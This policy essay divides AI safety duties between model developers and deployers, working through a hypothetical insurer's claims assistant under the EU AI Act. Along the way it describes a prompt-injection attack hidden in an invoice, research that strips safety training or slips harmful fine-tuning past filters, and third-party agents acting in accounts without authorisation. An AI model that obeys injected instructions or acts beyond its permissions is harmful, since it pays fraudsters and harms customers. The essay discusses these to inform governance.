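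Third-party agents can also affect a bank. Lawmakers have raised alarms about reports that such agents took unauthorised actions in consumers' accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that agents empowered to look for risk could set off a bank run. If thousands of depositors used agents built on the same model, the agents might all react to a rumour by withdrawing money within minutes. Examiners can ask whether the bank could cope, but they have no authority over the depositors or the model's developer.

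Michael Hsu, who led the OCC in 2024, proposed dividing responsibility between the companies that supply AI and those that use it. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he cited cloud computing, where customers and providers split security and maintenance work according to the level of service. For instance, a bank could be responsible for an agent's permissions, and the developer for warning the bank of changes to the model. Contracts can set out this division, but the bank would have to enforce the developer's share itself, possibly against a supplier it depends on.

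## How the practices differ for developers and deployers

An insurer that sells home insurance builds a claims assistant on a frontier model. (The insurer and all figures about its business and its tests are invented.) The model runs on the developer's servers, and the insurer reaches it over the internet and pays for each use. A customer with a burst pipe describes the damage and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The assistant looks up the policy, asks questions, and either pays the claim itself, up to €1,000, or passes it to an employee. Under EU law the insurer is both the provider of this system, because it built the system, and the deployer, because it uses it.

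### Development

A developer makes most of its choices before it knows that a particular company, such as an insurer, will be a customer. Under Partnership on AI's checklist for frontier models that customers reach over the internet, a developer should write down its plans for testing and risk management before development starts and forecast the model's capabilities before training it. It should then begin on a small scale, test for risks at each stage, and try the model in limited settings before a full release. The checklist also includes studying what could go wrong when customers build the model into unexpected products, but no developer can study every such product.

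At first, the insurer writes the assistant's instructions, connects it to the policy database and the payment system, sets the €1,000 limit, and decides which claims need an employee's approval, but does not train the model. These choices largely determine how much a mistake costs. If the model misreads an invoice, the error costs little when an employee catches it, but up to €1,000 when the assistant pays without approval. A mistake could cost far more if the assistant could also change customers' bank details.

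Some dangers need work from both companies. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice for the assistant to approve the claim. The developer can train the model to treat text in documents as information, not instructions, but this training sometimes fails, and the developer doesn't know that the assistant can make payments. The insurer knows this and can limit the payments, but can't change how the model processes an invoice.

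### Evaluation

The developer tests for dangerous capabilities and for how easily users can get around the model's restrictions. Partnership on AI wants outside evaluators to have enough access, computing power and time to run these tests too. The insurer has no reason to repeat this work.

The insurer still has to test its own assistant. Suppose it runs 500 realistic conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.6 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately this limit. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, a million conversations would include about 6,000 failures.

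This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones. If three employees wrote all 500, they probably left out cases such as a customer uploading the wrong invoice or describing two leaks at once. The true failure rate could then be higher than calculated.

The insurer can learn even less from the developer's general tests, although there may be many more of them. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 conversations on many subjects without a failure. The failure rate for that mix of subjects is probably below 0.003 per cent. But if only ten of the conversations were about home insurance claims, the failure rate for such claims could still be as high as 26 per cent. (This figure comes from the full calculation, because the shortcut is too rough for so few tests.) Even those ten would not have used the insurer's policies, instructions or payment system.

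When the assistant fails, the insurer may be unable to find out why. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The insurer doesn't have this access, and the developer, which does, doesn't know which answers about a policy are wrong. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) recommends that developers supply or suggest tests for companies that adapt their models. For example, the insurer could test its assistant by putting a developer's collection of hidden instructions into its own invoices.

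### Disclosure

The developer owes information to the public, to authorities and to the companies that build on its model. EU law entitles an insurer that builds on the model to some documentation, but not to the results of safety evaluations. The insurer has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, and should tell them how to reach a person.

The developer also needs information from the insurer. Rao and colleagues quote the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers learn how their models are used only if deployers monitor use or hear about it from customers, and then pass the information on. The insurer's conversations run through the developer's servers, but privacy law or promises to business customers may prevent anyone from sharing them. The insurer could instead send the developer a short description of each kind of fault, with names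 and addresses removed.

#### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual study, scores developers' transparency out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but the study found weaknesses in how they explain their methods, involve outsiders, enable others to reproduce the results, and report "train-test overlap", meaning that test questions also appeared in the training data.

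These gaps make a developer's published scores hard for the insurer to use. Suppose a developer reports that its model resisted 98 per cent of hidden instructions. If the developer doesn't explain its method, the insurer can't tell whether the instructions were in documents like invoices or how many attempts each attacker had. If the model saw the same attacks during training, it may do worse against new ones. And if no outsider took part, the insurer has to rely on the seller's own testing.

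The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, publishing the scores may improve the worst companies' behaviour without producing the detail that deployers need.

The average score also depends on which companies the researchers score and what they ask, so its fall does not prove that any particular company became more secretive. The index covers only public information, and a large insurer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. It was published eight months before the European Commission could fine model providers, so a later edition may show whether enforcement changed how much they disclose.

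### Incidents

Suppose a model update makes the assistant reject valid water damage claims. Like the clinic's software supplier, the insurer hears the complaints but can't see the cause or tell whether other companies are affected. It can switch the assistant off, reopen the rejected claims and keep the records.

The developer can compare reports from many customers and repair the model or restore the earlier version. Partnership on AI advises developers to notify partners of significant incidents and to decide in advance when they would restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it or retire it. Suspending the model would protect other insurers' customers but would also stop the assistant.

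The insurer may not know where to send a report. One participant in NIST's workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A hidden instruction in an invoice arguably involves both. Even if it's clear where to report, the developer must be able to tell which version of the model was involved and who else uses it. Williams and colleagues point to EU food law, which requires a business to be able to name both its suppliers and the businesses it supplied, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient to every affected product. A developer has such a customer list if it runs the model itself, but not if it publishes the weights.

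Different authorities may also oversee the developer and the insurer. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. Because the insurer built the claims assistant, a national authority may hold the complaints while the AI Office holds the model's safety report. If the developer had built and sold the assistant, the AI Office would oversee both.

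| | Developer | Insurer | What neither can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Trains the model, builds in safeguards and protects the weights | Writes instructions, connects data and limits payments | Stop hidden instructions from causing payments |
| Evaluation | Tests for dangerous capabilities and general resistance to misuse | Tests realistic claims with its own policies and tools | Find out why the assistant gives a wrong answer |
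| Disclosure | Explains the model's uses, limits and test results | Informs customers and reports faults to the developer | Give a full account of how the model behaves in use |
| Incidents | Repairs or suspends the model and warns other customers | Stops the assistant, corrects claims and keeps records | Trace a fault to its cause and find everyone it affected |

### When a deployer becomes a developer

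The insurer may later want to train the model further on its old claims letters (fine-tuning). A company that changes a model enough has in effect made a new one, and it would be odd for the original developer alone to answer for it. The AI Act doesn't specify how much change is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

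If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the developer trained its model with 3×10^25 operations and the insurer's fine-tuning uses 10^22. The table shows how far the insurer is from becoming a provider, and how much closer it would be if it fine-tuned a less powerful model.

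| Original model | Limit for the modification | Share of the limit that 10^22 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have used 3×10^25 | 10^25 | 0.1 per cent |
| Figure unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 | 0.3 per cent |
| Figure unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3×10^22 | 30 per cent |

The insurer would have to repeat its fine-tuning more than a thousand times to pass the limit in the first row, even if the repetitions were added together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission doesn't specify whether repetitions are added together.

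The fallback can be stricter than the main rule. A company that modified this model with 5×10^24 operations would stay below the limit if it knew the original figure, but would exceed the fallback if it didn't. Developers must give the figure to the AI Office when it asks, but they don't have to give it to companies that build on their models. A company that isn't told the figure could therefore take on duties it would otherwise have avoided.

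The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more computing power on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and that the rule is mainly forward-looking. It also argues that a model's original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the model's systemic risk, so the company that makes the change should assess that risk.

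A company that passes the limit normally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties, including evaluation, incident reporting and security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the documentation duties when it explains the limits on modifiers' duties, which could mislead a company that reads nothing else.

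It can also be unclear who made the modification. The insurer would supply the letters for fine-tuning, but the training would run on the developer's computers, and the developer would keep the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer might count as the modifier even though the insurer asked for the change.

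A company can become a model's provider without training the model. This happens when the developer supplies the model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU, but another company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. That company would then have to document the model, probably without the developer's help.

A separate rule covers changes to whole systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its new provider. For example, an insurer might buy an ordinary office assistant and adapt it to price life insurance, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The rule applies regardless of how much computing power the modification takes, so it could cover an insurer that changes only the assistant's instructions and the data it can reach.

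### Small changes that weaken safeguards

The one-third rule is easy to apply, but the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of the effect on its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people undid a model's safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving its capabilities. Other researchers used OpenAI's own service to secretly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. They got past both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

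The insurer should worry most about a third finding, that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. If the insurer trained the model on thousands of letters that approve claims and none that refuse an improper request, the model might write better letters but also become more willing to reveal another customer's address. The insurer wouldn't notice unless it tested for this.

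The computing power used to train a model is also a poor measure of its capabilities. Williams and colleagues report a study of techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it choose among several answers. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than training with five times as much computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A company can also connect a model to new tools, or write better instructions for it, without any training.

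The Commission's underlying test is better than its numerical limit, because removing safeguards could significantly change a model's systemic risk even if the modification is small. Orrick confirms that a company modifying a model can become a provider for reasons other than the computing power it uses. But the Commission's General FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original training compute. A company that removed safeguards with a small modification could therefore quote the FAQ in its defence. The guidelines do not bind courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

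Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with "downstream developers", their term for companies that modify models. The term covers both fine-tuning a model and changing the software around it, so it would include the insurer if it did either.

Governments could regulate these companies directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification, but it would have to supervise thousands of companies, many of them small. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

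Governments could instead require the original developers to guard against modifications by vetting customers, watching for suspicious fine-tuning, or leaving a safety margin in their own assessments. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But a cautious developer might forbid useful changes or keep customers' conversations for longer. Many of these safeguards are also impractical once anyone can download the model's weights, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to make changes that it isn't allowed to make itself.

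The last option is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits. Lawsuits can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, but only after the harm occurs, and an injured person may struggle to prove which company's carelessness caused it.

Williams and colleagues prefer a combination that starts with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and adds duties for modifiers if harm continues. The modifiers' duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the developer. The modifier would then have to register and show either that its changes did not raise the risk too far or that it had brought the risk back down.

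This proposal would cover an insurer that deliberately removed the model's refusals, however little computing power it used. It would probably not cover an insurer that weakened them by accident, because that insurer didn't know about the change or have a reason to suspect it. A developer could give customers a reason to suspect such changes by warning all of them that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and providing a short test to run afterwards.

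The evidence for new regulation is still limited. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused harm, and suggest the link between modification and harm may be hard to prove. The experiments show such changes are possible, but most of them used models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have been trying to make safeguards harder to remove. This supports starting with guidance, provided someone also records whether the models involved in incidents had been modified.

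### Who should carry a duty

One answer is to give each duty to the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 200 insurers use the same model, and it too readily follows instructions hidden in documents. Reducing the problem would cost the developer €2 million. The same result would cost the insurers €50,000 each, or €10 million in total, so the developer should do the work. Williams and colleagues likewise think it sensible to start with the original developers, which generally have the money and expertise to reduce risks.

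The same reasoning can point to the insurer. Whether a policy covers a leak that began before the customer bought coverage depends on that insurer's wording. The developer would have to study 200 sets of policies to prevent mistakes that each insurer could find with its own test cases. Williams and colleagues note that a company that adapts a model to one purpose may also find the risks easier to foresee. This matters when a court decides whether the company took reasonable care.

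Some people would make deployers responsible for safety because they know how the model is used. This works well for permissions, payment limits and complaints, but badly for flaws in the model's weights, which deployers can't repair. If regulators held deployers responsible for everything that happened in their products, developers would have less reason to fix those flaws.

A shared duty makes sense where two safeguards are better than one. If the developer's training stops 95% of hidden instructions and the insurer's own check stops 90% of the rest, only one in 200 gets through. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently. If the insurer uses the same model to check invoices, a trick that fools the assistant may also fool the checker. Each company may also do less because it expects the other to catch the problem.

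Aviation regulators require a company that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft to test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only the new part. They scrutinize minor changes less. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that modifies an AI model should similarly show that the modified model still falls within the limits of the developer's safety case. The company could do this only if the developer let it see the relevant parts of the safety case.

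The most workable division is like the one Michael Hsu proposed for banks and their AI suppliers, in which each company is responsible for what it controls and gives the other the information it needs. Where both could reduce a risk, as with hidden instructions, regulators should set the minimum each must do, so that neither can just blame the other.

If an insurer's AI assistant rejects a valid claim, the customer shouldn't have to work out whether the insurer or the model's developer was at fault. The customer has a contract with the insurer and can demand payment from it. Whether the insurer can recover the cost of a fault in the model depends largely on its contract with the developer, which may require either company to cover the other's losses.
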